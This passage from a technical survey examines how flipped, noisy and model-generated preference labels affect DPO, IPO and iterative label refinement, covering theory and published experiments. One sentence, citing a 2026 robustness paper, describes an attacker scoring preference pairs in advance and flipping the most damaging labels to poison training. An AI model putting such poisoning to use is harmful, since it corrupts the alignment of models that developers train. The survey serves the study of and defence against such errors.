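Liang and colleagues argue that unequal error rates reduce to equal ones in preference data, because swapping the positions of the two responses also swaps the label. This holds for errors that depend on which response comes first in the record, if the order is random, but not for errors that depend on length or style, because swapping positions doesn't change either response's length or style.

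### One label per pair

The balance in the opening example depends on the 10 labels that disagree with the majority. Their weight increases as the margin grows, which eventually stops the margin from growing further. A typical preference dataset has only one label per pair, so no pair has dissenting labels. The observed preference for each pair is then exactly 100% or 0%, and its log-odds are infinite.

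Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the KL penalty no longer restrains the policy when one response always beats the other. The Bradley-Terry model then needs an infinite gap between the two rewards. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(reward/β), and an infinite gap divided by any beta is still infinite, so the losing response gets a probability of zero whatever beta is. They point out that this can easily happen even when the true preference is 80%, because a few labels may all agree by chance. Three labels at 80% all favour the better response about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and if a pair has only one label, one response always wins in the data.

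A wrong label does more damage under these conditions than the theorem on random flips suggests. When the observed preference is 0.74, a single label favours the worse response 26% of the time. The loss on such a pair is lowest when the better response has zero probability, so the flip reverses the preference on that pair instead of shrinking it. The theorem still applies if the network averages over many similar pairs, since correct labels on some can outweigh wrong labels on others. It stops applying once the network has enough capacity and training time to memorise individual pairs.

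RLHF uses the same labels, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that it is less affected in practice. Developers regularise the reward model, so it never fits the infinite rewards. The reward gaps stay finite, and the KL penalty in the next stage can still keep the policy close to the reference model. DPO loses this protection when it removes the reward model.

They tested the argument on a toy problem with three possible responses, no prompt and one label for each of the three pairs. The labels put the responses in a consistent order. After 18,000 steps with Adam, DPO gave all the probability to the top response at every beta they tried. A response that never won a comparison also ended with zero probability. They expect responses that never win to be much more common in real data, where most responses appear only once or twice.

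### IPO and its limits

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the log-odds. When preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, RLHF and DPO have the same optimum as a method that maximises the average log-odds of winning, minus the KL penalty. On this scale, raising a win rate from 99% to 99.6% is worth about as much as raising it from 50% to 72%. Their alternative, IPO (identity preference optimisation), maximises the win rate itself, which can't exceed 100%. For each pair, it minimises

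( h − 1/(2β) )²

where h is the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. IPO therefore gives h a target instead of rewarding every increase. With a beta of 0.1, the target is 5, so the policy should favour the chosen response by a factor of about 148 more than the reference model does. In the toy problem, IPO stayed close to the reference model when beta was large.

IPO also fits wrong labels as if they were correct. When a pair has many labels that disagree, the optimum is (2q − 1)/(2β). For the 90% preference at a beta of 0.1, the optimal difference is 4.0 with clean labels and 2.4 with 20% flips. If a pair has only one label and it is wrong, the target is −5, which still reverses the preference. But this target is finite and developers can set its size through beta, whereas DPO's loss on that pair keeps falling as the policy moves further toward the wrong response.

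Bounding the difference within each pair may also fail to protect the rest of the model. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that training on Anthropic's dialogue data with either DPO or IPO significantly lowered scores on tests of everyday reasoning (HellaSwag) and mathematics (GSM8K and MATH). The paper attributes this to a failure of KL regularisation in both methods. Its own method, which adds a separate penalty for departing from the reference model, maintained the scores. The comparison comes from researchers promoting a rival method, but the explanation is plausible because IPO, like DPO, constrains the policy only on the responses in its dataset.

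### Training that stops early

Few developers train DPO until the loss stops falling, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as one remaining safeguard. Im and Li prove a theorem for DPO, IPO and similar losses that covers such limited training, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value.

The setting is much simpler than ordinary text generation. The prompts fall into two groups, each with a different token as its correct response, and every preference pair compares those two tokens. The network represents each prompt as a unit vector in d dimensions. Within each group, these vectors cluster around a central direction, following a von Mises-Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve on the surface of a sphere. γ measures how tight the clusters are relative to d, and 2φ is the angle between their centres. Half of the N training pairs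 come from each group, and each label flips independently with probability ε.

The theorem requires the following:

- at least 25 training pairs and 64 dimensions
- a sufficiently large angle between the clusters, with tan φ no greater than √(log N)
- a training time below a limit proportional to 1/β²
- a flip rate no greater than 1/2 − O( ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N) )

With probability at least 1 − 4/N − 8/(N²d²), the error is then at most c · exp( −dγ² / (5(2 + γ)) ) for some constant c. The error is the share of new, correctly labelled pairs on which the model does not prefer the right response.

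The flip rate affects only whether the guarantee applies. It doesn't appear in the error bound, so within the permitted range the bound is the same for 5% flips as for none. One step of the proof requires the constant hidden by the O(·) notation to be at least 3/2. With γ equal to 1, that step allows flip rates of up to about 36% for 10,000 pairs and 22% for 2,000 pairs, but none for 200 pairs. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of pairs needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), so going from 20% to 40% flips requires at least nine times as much data.

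Loose clusters make the guarantee much weaker. With 512 dimensions, the exponential term is negligible when γ is 1 but about 0.47 when γ is 1/8, which makes the guarantee hardly better than guessing.

Im and Li checked these predictions by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on questions Anthropic had written to test for particular behaviours. One set tested for a desire to remove safety precautions, and the other for a willingness to make acausal trades (bargains between parties that cannot influence each other). In the second set, the model's representations of the two kinds of prompt were about 3.6 times as far apart as in the first, and accuracy held up at higher flip rates. As the flip rate approached 50%, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line towards chance, as the theory predicts.

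The starting model also mattered. On the safety-precautions set, the distance between the two groups was 3.3 for Llama-3.2-3B, 5.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and 7.2 for the instruction-tuned version of the 8B model. Models with a larger distance were more robust to flipped labels, so the same wrong labels can do more harm when the starting model is weak.

Extending these results to long responses is a large step, because the responses in the experiments were at most six tokens long and the equations in the proof describe only the model's last layer. Im and Li also expect the theorem to hold with the average flip rate when rates vary across samples. That seems safe only if the rates are unrelated to the content of the prompts and responses, which is not the case with a length-biased judge.

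### Correct labels and a reversed order

DPO can also learn the wrong order even when every label is correct. Its derivation ignores the limits on what a real network can produce. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that when the policy cannot express the true reward, DPO picks the expressible reward whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones in KL divergence. Pairs of responses that are compared more often count more in this fit. If the policy could express the true reward, the number of comparisons would not affect the optimum.

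Their example has three responses, best, middle and worst, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The policy has a single parameter, θ, and gives them probabilities proportional to e^−θ, e^θ and 1, respectively. The reference model has θ = 0, so each response starts with a probability of one third. Raising θ makes the middle response more probable relative to the worst, as it should be, but also makes the best response less probable. No value of θ puts all three in the right order.

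The labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The middle response beats the worst 73% of the time, the best beats the middle 73% of the time, and the best beats the worst 88% of the time. Comparisons between middle and worst favour a positive θ, and the other two kinds favour a negative one. The counts decide which side wins. With a beta of 1 and unlimited data, minimising the DPO loss gives these results:

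| Response | Reference model | DPO, equal counts | DPO, ten times as many middle-worst comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best (reward 2) | 33% | 48% | 21% |
| Middle (reward 1) | 33% | 21% | 47% |
| Worst (reward 0) | 33% | 31% | 32% |
| Average reward | 1.00 | 1.17 | 0.90 |

When the comparison counts are lopsided, DPO makes the best response the least probable of the three, and the average reward falls below that of the untrained model. This reversal takes only about 365 comparisons between the middle and worst responses if the dataset contains 100 of each of the other two kinds. Gopalan and colleagues' general analysis is an approximation that becomes accurate as beta grows, but in this small example the reversal happens at any beta.

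RLHF with an accurate reward model would avoid this failure even with the same one-parameter policy. The reference model has an average reward of 1.00 and a KL penalty of zero, so any policy that scores at least as well on RLHF's objective must have an average reward of at least 1.00.

Synthetic datasets can easily have lopsided comparison counts. For example, a developer who samples pairs from a weak model will get many comparisons between middling and bad responses and few that include a very good one.

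One parameter for three responses is an extreme restriction. Language models have billions of parameters but far more possible responses, so some misfit is certain, though its size is unknown. Gopalan and colleagues offer indirect evidence that this misfit matters. Their modified method, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to the reward of each training response, with a penalty that limits the offsets to directions the policy can't express. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. But UltraFeedback's labels come from a model, and the offsets could also compensate for some wrong labels, so the gain doesn't show which problem the method fixed.

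A larger network would reduce this kind of misfit, but it can't help when no reward fits the preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, log-odds add, so if the best response beats the middle one by 1 and the middle one beats the worst by 1, the best must beat the worst by 2. Wills and colleagues measure how far observed preferences depart from this rule and prove that the departure can add loss to DPO that no larger network can remove.

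Random flips cause a small departure from the rule even when the true preferences obey it. With 20% flips, the log-odds of 1, 1 and 2 become 0.57, 0.57 and 0.99, so the first two add up to 1.14 instead of 0.99. According to a bound from Wills and colleagues, this mismatch adds at most about 0.001 to the average loss of a sufficiently flexible model, compared with a starting loss of 0.693.

A biased judge can produce preferences that are far from consistent with any single reward function. Suppose A is slightly better than B, B is slightly better than C, and each is shorter than the next. A judge that favors the longer response when quality is close, and the better response when the difference is clear, will prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C. If it makes each of these choices 74% of the time, the log-odds around the cycle add up to 3.1 instead of zero. With equal numbers of each comparison,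 the best-fitting reward is the same for all three responses, so DPO would learn no preference among them, however large the network.

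## Experiments that flip preference labels on purpose

In theory, given unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, randomly flipped labels weaken the preferences DPO learns but don't change which response it prefers in each pair until half the labels are wrong. To test this in practice, researchers swap "chosen" and "rejected" in a known share of a dataset's pairs and train one model at each flip rate. They evaluate every model on data without swaps. Since only the flip rate changes, a difference between models that is larger than the variation between repeated runs must come from the swaps.

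Most of these experiments report one of two measures. Preference accuracy is the share of held-out pairs on which the policy's margin favours the chosen response, and measuring it doesn't require the policy to generate text. Win rate is the share of new prompts on which a judge prefers the policy's response to a baseline's. The baseline is usually the SFT model that DPO started from, so a win rate of 50% means that DPO brought no improvement.

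"Clean" data usually means only that the researchers added no errors of their own. If 25% of a dataset's original labels are wrong and the researchers flip 20% of all the labels at random, 35% end up wrong (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2).

### Flip rates up to 50%

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), an early study, created its own preference labels. The researchers trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. They then trained T5-Large (770 million parameters) with SFT, used it to generate eight responses to each prompt, and grouped these at random into four pairs. After labelling the pairs with the reward model, they corrupted some of the labels and ran DPO with a beta of 0.5. They used the same reward model to compare the result with the SFT model. The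 experiments covered summaries of Reddit posts and Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, with five to ten repeats.

They corrupted the labels in three ways:

- Random noise flips every pair with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise draws each label with Bradley-Terry odds, after dividing the reward gap by a temperature γ.
- Gaussian noise adds a separate random error to each response's score and labels the pair by the noisy scores.

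Stochastic and Gaussian noise mostly flip the labels of pairs with similar scores. For example, stochastic noise on the summaries reached 20% at a γ of 0.9, where a pair with scores 0.5 apart gets the wrong label 36% of the time and a pair with scores 4 apart about 1% of the time.

When the noise rate was below 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The 30-point drop reported in the paper's abstract therefore occurred as noise approached 50%, the rate at which labels are random. The policy still beat the SFT model more than half the time at 45% noise, but did slightly worse than the SFT model at 50%.

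Counting explains much of this shape. Among 100 labels with 10% noise, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by 80. That surplus falls to 60 at 20% noise, 20 at 40% and zero at 50%, so the same 10-point increase in noise removes a quarter of the surplus when it starts from 10% and all of it when it starts from 40%.

Gao and colleagues also collected published error rates for preference labels from humans, reward models and language-model judges, and put the usual range at 20% to 40%. If those errors behaved like the simulated ones, cutting the error rate from 40% to 30% would help more than cutting it from 20% to 10%.

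They found no significant difference between the three kinds of noise at the same rate. This is a little surprising, because a wrong label on a close pair should do less harm than one on a clear pair. Other work suggests that it matters which labels are wrong. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) scores how much flipping a particular pair's label could change the training objective. The score doesn't depend on which response the label favours, so an attacker could compute it before training and flip the most damaging pairs first. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), where the chance of a flip varied from pair to pair, DPO and other methods lost accuracy faster on the HH_Golden dataset than on UltraFeedback. The researchers attribute this to chosen and rejected responses differing more in HH_Golden.

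This is relevant to datasets with a large quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses, like the Delta Learning pairs. Their labels are rarely wrong, but a wrong one would teach the policy to prefer a much worse response, and the large difference would be easy to learn.

Gao and colleagues also tried to limit the damage by raising beta, which didn't help in general and hurt in some cases, such as random noise on the summaries. They also tried more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), which was clearly harmful. Both methods restrain learning from correct labels as well as wrong ones.

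Filtering out low-confidence pairs worked better and helped significantly with some types of noise. It should suit stochastic and Gaussian noise, where errors cluster on pairs whose responses are close in quality. Random flips are just as common on pairs with a clear winner, so filtering by confidence would not necessarily remove them.

*CompassDPO* (2026), a later paper, also reports that plain DPO is highly sensitive to flipped labels. Its experiments flipped 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a dataset of safety preferences, and all the methods tested got worse as the flip rate rose.

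### Several rounds of DPO

Developers sometimes run DPO in several rounds. The policy from each round generates the responses for the next round and serves as its reference model. An error learned in one round then becomes part of the reference model, so the KL penalty no longer discourages it.

Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, tested label flipping on Llama 3.2 3B. They fine-tuned the model on 10,000 examples from Anthropic's helpfulness data, then ran three rounds of DPO on 12,000 training examples with a beta of 0.1. The first round used the dataset's human preferences. After each round, the policy wrote new responses, a 13-billion-parameter reward model labelled them, and Fu and Xue flipped a fixed share of the labels at random. The table gives the win rate of standard DPO against the SFT model, judged by GPT-4.1-nano.

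| Flip rate | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% |

Without added flips, the model improved in every round. With 10% or 30% flips, it improved in the second round but got worse in the third. The test set had 1,000 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a drop of two points could be due to chance. Other measures support the decline at 10%, though. On prompts from UltraFeedback, which the model had not trained on, the win rate fell from 57.4% to 51.1% between the second and third rounds, and the average score from the reward model also fell.

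Fu and Xue attribute these declines to errors that build up from round to round. They therefore use a weighted merge of all earlier policies as the reference model. This raised the third-round win rate by 8.7 points at a flip rate of 10%, 5.7 points at 30%, and 6.9 points with no added flips. Since the gain was about as large without added flips, the merge probably fixes something besides flipped labels, such as a reference model that moves too far each round.

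### When most of the labels are reversed

In the row for 70% flips, most labels favour the worse response, so the dataset is equivalent to one with the opposite goal and 30% noise. A model that gets steadily worse on it is learning the majority preference in the labels. Fu and Xue instead cite the fall from 49.2% to 42.8% as evidence that noise accumulates.

In *Triple Preference Optimization*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a Llama 3 base model on good responses from UltraFeedback, then ran DPO on 40,000 preference pairs with none, half or all of the labels flipped. With the original labels, DPO raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 39.2% to 45.1%. It also raised the win rate from 1.7% to 5.3% on Arena-Hard, in which GPT-4o compares answers to 500 difficult prompts with those of an older GPT-4 model. With every label flipped, both scores dropped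 to zero.

The researchers call flipping every label 100% judgment noise, although the flips aren't random. Each label carries as much information as before, but reversed, as if someone had asked for the worse response. An algorithm that learns well from preferences should therefore do badly after training on this dataset if good answers still score higher on the test.

Still, failing every mathematics problem is more drastic than learning to prefer weaker answers, many of which were probably coherent. DPO may have lowered the probability of good responses so much that the model could no longer write usable ones.

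Saeidi and colleagues' own method kept an acceptable score even with all pairs swapped. Its loss includes a supervised term that raises the probability of a third, "gold" response to each prompt, and the researchers left those responses clean. The method therefore trained on correct examples alongside the reversed preferences, whereas DPO had seen correct examples only beforehand, during SFT. The comparison shows the value of keeping good examples in the loss, but it doesn't measure robustness to ordinary labelling errors. With 50% of pairs swapped, the labels favour neither response on average, and with 100% swapped, they consistently favour the wrong one. Ordinary error rates lie between 0% and 50%, a range the experiment didn't test.

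### Corruption that hardly lowers some scores

Two studies seem to show that a model can tolerate bad labels or even benefit from them, but both used a form of corruption other than plain label flipping.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*, corrupted 20% or 40% of the UltraFeedback pairs used to train Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model had already gone through SFT on other UltraFeedback prompts. DPO then ran for 115 updates with a beta of 0.01 and trained only a small set of added weights (a method called LoRA). These are the results for plain DPO, averaged over five runs:

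| Measure | Clean | 20% corrupted | 40% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference accuracy on UltraFeedback | 53.9% | 50.1% | 43.0% |
| LiveBench, instruction following | 24.2% | 24.5% | 24.3% |
| IFBench, precise instructions | 12.8% | 12.3% | 12.5% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 49.4% | 49.5% | 56.4% |

Preference accuracy fell by almost 11 points, but scores on LiveBench and IFBench, the two benchmarks that require the model to write answers, changed by less than one point. On RewardBench 2, where the policy scores ready-made answers by their log-ratios, the heaviest corruption gave the best result, by more than the variation between runs. Jia and colleagues describe the results on these benchmarks only as mixed.

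The flat scores are weak evidence of robustness, because DPO had achieved little even on clean data. An accuracy of 53.9% is close to guessing, and the higher average over all of training, 56.1%, suggests that the clean run got worse as it went on. The benchmark results also leave out the SFT model, so they can't show whether DPO had any effect on instruction following that corrupted labels could have undone.

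Jia and colleagues also changed the text of the pairs. For each selected prompt, they replaced the chosen response with a rejected response to some other prompt, and the rejected response with a chosen response to yet another prompt. A question about boiling eggs might then have a poor answer about tax returns as the chosen response and a good answer about French verbs as the rejected one. The label is reversed in that it favours the lower-quality text, but neither text answers the question.

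This may explain why accuracy fell below 50% even though most pairs were intact, which plain random flips should not cause. Responses to different prompts usually differ more in topic and length than two responses to the same prompt, so each corrupted pair may have had a stronger effect than an intact one. Jia and colleagues did not test plain flips separately, so this is a guess.

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) found in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* that noise slightly raised accuracy. Their method adds a second kind of label to DPO, which compares two preference pairs and marks the one with the larger difference in quality as stronger. Training then pushes the stronger pair's margin above the weaker pair's current margin. The researchers flipped only these second labels, at rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, again with Llama 3.2 3B and UltraFeedback.

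This kind of flip swaps the roles of the two pairs but keeps the "chosen" and "rejected" labels within each pair. Even at a flip rate of 50%, the model never trains on a response that the researchers deliberately mislabelled as better, so we can't use the result to tell how plain DPO handles swapped responses.

With random flips, accuracy rose slightly in one of the method's two versions. That version compares every pair with weaker ones equally often, and it tends to fit pairs with small differences at the expense of clear ones. Chittepu and colleagues think the noise reduces this overfitting. In both versions, the win rate fell as more labels were flipped, so the extra accuracy did not lead to better writing.

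In a further test, they made label errors more likely when the two pairs were similar in strength, using a temperature from 1 to 16. If the pairs' quality differences are 2 points apart, the label is correct 88% of the time at temperature 1 and 53% at temperature 16. Accuracy still rose from 80.6% to 84.3%, and the win rate stayed at 56%. The strength labels seem to contribute little to accuracy in this version of the method, since accuracy is highest when they are nearly random.

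### Why the results differ

The choice of measure accounts for some of the disagreement. Preference accuracy directly measures what a flipped label reverses. Gao and colleagues' win rate is also closely tied to the labels, because the same reward model supplied both. Benchmarks of mathematics or precise instruction following depend mostly on abilities learned in pretraining and SFT, which DPO may leave unchanged whether its labels are right or wrong. Their scores can therefore stay flat even when preference accuracy falls sharply.

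The amount of training also matters. At the start of DPO every pair has the same weight, so the average gradient at a flip rate of ε is (1 − 2ε) times the clean one. A short run should therefore lose about 20% of its gain at a flip rate of 10% and about 60% at 30%. Fu and Xue's first round closely matches this. The clean run gained 8.2 points over the SFT model, and flips removed 17% of that gain at the 10% rate and 63% at 30%. In a longer run on more data, the model sees enough correct labels to learn the right order for most pairs despite the flips, so the damage stays small until the flip rate nears 50%, as Gao and colleagues found. They had four pairs for each prompt and up to 93,000 summarisation prompts, compared with Fu and Xue's 12,000 training examples.

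Longer training doesn't fully protect a model from flipped labels, however. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* tests plain DPO after one and two passes through the data, measuring win rates against a model trained for two passes on clean labels. A win rate of 50% therefore means no loss from corruption, whereas in Gao and colleagues' experiment it meant no gain from DPO.

| Labels | One pass | Two passes |
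|---|---|---|
| Clean | 37.8% | 50.0% |
| Lightest corruption | 33.6% | 45.9% |
| Medium corruption | 30.1% | 41.7% |
| Heaviest corruption | 26.4% | 34.5% |

The second pass helped at every level, but least with the heaviest corruption, so the gap between clean and heavily corrupted labels grew from 11.4 points to 15.5. In Chittepu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a second pass lowered plain DPO's accuracy on UltraFeedback from 71.2% to 68.4% without any added flips. A developer can't tell from the number of passes alone whether a model still has something to learn or has started to memorise individual pairs, including the mislabelled ones.

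The effect of model size is harder to assess because the studies also differed in data, measures and training settings. Their models ranged from 770 million parameters in Gao and colleagues' study to 8 billion in Saeidi and colleagues'. Im and Li found that larger models were more robust to flips, but they tested only very short responses.

The state of the model before DPO may matter as much as its size. Saeidi and colleagues ran DPO on 10,000 pairs, without added noise, after SFT on either 10,000 or 20,000 good responses. The GSM8K score was 36.7% with 10,000 responses and 49.8% with 20,000. The supervised stage alone caused this 13-point difference, so differences in SFT could easily hide or exaggerate the effect of wrong labels in comparisons between studies.

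### What random flips leave out

Gao and colleagues used Gaussian noise to imitate an imperfect reward model, but they drew each response's error independently from the same distribution, so a long response was as likely to gain from it as a short one. A real reward model that overrates long answers will do so on thousands of prompts, making length a reliable predictor of the labels that the policy can learn. Random errors have no such pattern, so the policy can fit them only by memorising individual pairs.

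Swapping labels also leaves the responses unchanged. If a weak model wrote two bad answers to most prompts, the dataset would still contain those answers at any flip rate. Five studies trained on known shares of corrupted labels and described their starting models in detail. All five began DPO after SFT, so they don't show how a model without SFT would respond to the same errors.

Language models scored the responses in both the training and test pairs of UltraFeedback, so the two sets of labels can share a bias. If the scorers favour long answers, a policy that learns this bias will agree with more of the test labels, and its preference accuracy will go up. Flipping training labels at random makes the bias harder to learn, so some of the accuracy lost in such an experiment may be agreement with the scorers' mistakes. To distinguish this from a real decline in the policy's judgement, researchers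 need test labels from a source that doesn't share the bias, such as careful human experts or a program that can check the answers.

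## Experiments with preference labels made by models

Some researchers have models label the preference data for tasks with known correct answers, then measure how well DPO performs when trained on those labels. This lets them study mistakes that random label flips can't reproduce, such as those that follow a pattern or cluster on hard prompts.

### Weak supervisors for stronger models

In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) used small models to supervise larger ones. The small models stand in for people supervising a model on tasks too hard for those people to do reliably. They supplied both the example responses for SFT and the comparisons for DPO.

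For the mathematics problems in GSM8K, the procedure was as follows:

1. The researchers split the training questions in half and fine-tuned a small model on correct solutions to the first half.
2. The small model wrote solutions to the second half, some of them wrong. The larger model then had SFT on these solutions.
3. Another copy of the small model learned to pick the better of two answers. Its training pairs set a correct solution against one from a half-trained version of the small model.
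4. The larger model wrote six answers to each question in the second half, which gave three pairs. The small judge labelled them, and DPO trained the larger model on the labels.

The last step was repeated for several rounds, each using new answers from the latest model. Gemma 2B supervised Mistral 7B on these problems, and in a separate run Mistral 7B supervised Llama 3 70B. The other tasks were BIRD, in which a model writes SQL queries for a database, and SaferPaca, which mixes ordinary instructions with unsafe requests that the model should refuse.

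After SFT on the small model's solutions, the larger model did better than the small model in every setting, an effect known as weak-to-strong generalisation. It still did clearly worse than the same model trained on correct solutions, because it had learned some of the small model's mistakes.

DPO, which should have corrected those mistakes, improved the model little or not at all and sometimes made it worse. With Gemma 2B supervising Mistral 7B, accuracy on GSM8K was 35.9% after the first round of DPO and 34.1% after the fourth. In these runs, the researchers kept only the 15% of comparisons in which the judge was most confident. When they used all the comparisons, accuracy after one round was 32%. Filtering by confidence therefore helped a good deal, but not enough to make further rounds worthwhile.

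The failure could have come from the labels or from the flawed starting model, so the researchers ran DPO again with a perfect judge that checked answers against the known solutions. This time DPO improved both the flawed model and a better starting model that had undergone SFT only on the small model's correct solutions. DPO was less effective when it started from the flawed model, but correct labels were enough to produce an improvement.

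The experiment did not include the remaining combination, a good starting model with an unreliable judge. Unfortunately, this is probably the most common case in practice, where a developer has decent SFT data and a cheap judge of unknown quality. The results show that bad labels can cancel DPO's benefit when the starting model is flawed, but not how much the same labels would harm a good one.

### Beta and the quality of the labels

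Ye and colleagues also varied beta with three judges: the small model, the perfect judge, and an even mixture of the two. With perfect labels, smaller values of beta consistently gave better results. As the labels got worse, small values began to hurt results, and with the small model as judge, only a suitably large beta gave any improvement over SFT.

The researchers blame overoptimisation. A large beta limits how far the policy follows the judge's mistakes by keeping it close to the SFT model. But in the runs with perfect labels, accuracy rose most in the models that had moved furthest from the SFT model, as measured by KL divergence. A model that has learned many errors from bad demonstrations needs to change a lot to correct them, and a beta large enough to protect it from a bad judge prevents that change.

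In a more extreme case, *Learning from Saturated Data* (Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base only on arithmetic questions for which all eight of its sampled answers were correct. In one example, 381 − 706 − 602 + 383, two answers reach −544 and differ only in wording and layout. The model itself compared the eight answers in pairs and picked the one it judged better each time. The answer with the most wins became the chosen response, and the one with the fewest became the rejected response.

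The training sums were easy, with three to six terms, and the test sums had six to ten. In the table, pass@1 is the average share of correct answers, and pass@8 is the share of questions with at least one correct answer in eight attempts.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.63% | 51.50% |
| SFT on correct answers | 14.62% | 51.00% |
| DPO, beta 0.1 | 5.06% | 26.00% |
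| DPO, beta 0.3 | 6.50% | 31.00% |
| DPO, beta 0.5 | 8.75% | 38.00% |
| DPO, beta 2 | 12.81% | 52.00% |
| DPO, beta 5 | 13.56% | 53.00% |

With beta at the common setting of 0.1, DPO cut the model's accuracy by about half, although every response in the training data was correct. Accuracy rose with every increase in beta up to the largest value tested, so an even larger value might have done slightly better.

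The five DPO runs used the same learning rate (5 × 10⁻⁶), and each made four passes through the data. Hiss and colleagues don't list the batch size of each run, and they tried sizes from 2 to 16 across the study, so beta may not have been the only difference between the runs. Even so, a trend this steady and large is hard to attribute to batch size.

The comparison with SFT is less controlled, because the researchers tuned the learning rate, batch size and training length separately for each method. With 200 test questions and eight answers to each, a score near 14% has a standard error of at least 0.9 points, so SFT's lead of about one point over the best DPO run could be chance. On another training set, drawn from harder maths problems like those in the test, SFT's lead was more convincing (19.4% against 14.0%).

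Hiss and colleagues suggest that the judge could hardly tell the answers apart, which would make many of the labels close to arbitrary. Another possible cause is that DPO started here from a base model with no SFT.

Both studies used optimisers that rescale the gradients (RMSprop in one, AdamW in the other), which removes much of beta's effect on the speed of early training. The benefit of a large beta therefore probably came from limiting how far the policy moved from the reference model later in training.

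### Sweeps that point elsewhere

Besides unreliable labels, a large gap between the two responses in a pair can be a reason to use a large beta. In the earlier *β-DPO* study, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained small Pythia models on two versions of Anthropic's dialogue data. One version kept the original pairs, in which the two responses are often similar. The other kept the chosen responses but replaced each rejected response with one written by a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, which widened the gap between the two. Raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered one model's win rate from 42% to 33% on the original pairs, but raising beta tended to help on the pairs with a large gap.

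The labels in the second version were probably at least as accurate as those in the first, since a Pythia-2.8B response will usually be the worse of the two, yet the second version needed the larger beta. One possible reason is that responses from different sources differ in style as well as quality, so a small beta would let the policy move far towards one style without getting any better. When Wu and colleagues call the close pairs "high quality", they are referring to the size of the gap, not the accuracy of the labels.

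Their method, β-DPO, sets beta anew for each batch:

beta for the batch = [ 1 + α · (M − M₀) ] · β₀

Here M is the batch's average margin, M₀ is a running average over earlier batches, β₀ is the usual beta, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. If β₀ is 0.1 and α is 0.5, a batch whose average margin is 1 above M₀ gets a beta of 0.15.

If a policy has learned the right preference, it gives a mislabelled pair a negative margin, which lowers M and therefore beta. The formula thus constrains the policy less when it trains on wrong labels. Averaging over a batch weakens this effect. Wu and colleagues also filter out pairs with unusually high or low margins, noting that the very low ones may be labelling errors. This filter seems essential if a dataset contains many wrong labels.

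Beta hardly mattered in *TrueBrief* (2026), where Lakara, Shi and Silavong trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to write summaries that stick to the source text. They made each rejected summary from a good one by replacing names and figures with false ones, then rewriting some sentences to include unsupported claims. They tried seven values of beta from 0.2 to 0.8 and measured faithfulness, the share of a summary's statements that GPT-4o classified as supported by the source. Scores ranged from 0.634 to 0.651, with beta values of 0.5 and 0.8 tied for the highest. In the paper's main experiments, a DPO model of the same size had a standard deviation of 0.02 on this measure, so the differences between beta values could be noise.

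This result doesn't contradict the others, because the researchers knew which summary they had damaged, so the labels were correct. The range of beta was also narrow, with the largest value four times the smallest, compared with fifty times in the arithmetic experiment. Accuracy in that experiment was still only 8.75% at a beta of 0.5.

A value of beta that works in one of these studies may not work in another, because the tasks, models, amounts of data and learning rates differed. The summarisation study used a default learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴, twenty times that of the arithmetic runs. The direction of beta's effect within a study can carry over, but it depends on the labels and on how easily the policy can tell the two responses apart.

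### Using comparisons to repair the demonstrations

Since DPO could not make the large changes that were needed, Ye and colleagues looked for another use for the comparisons. Their method, iterative label refinement (ILR), uses them to improve the SFT data and then trains the model again from the start. Each round has five steps:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves.
2. Train one model on each half with SFT.
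3. Let each model write new responses to the prompts in the half that it hasn't seen.
4. Ask the unreliable judge to compare each new response with the existing demonstration, and replace the demonstration if the new response wins. In the experiments with small models as judges, at most 15% of the demonstrations could change in one round, starting with those on which the judge was most confident.
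5. Train a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the whole updated set.

The split matters because a model tends to repeat the mistakes in its training examples, but on unseen prompts it often does better than the demonstrations it learned from. This is the same weak-to-strong effect as before.

The table gives accuracy on GSM8K with Gemma 2B supervising Mistral 7B.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
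|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| DPO, new responses paired with the demonstrations | 36.3% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 34.8% |
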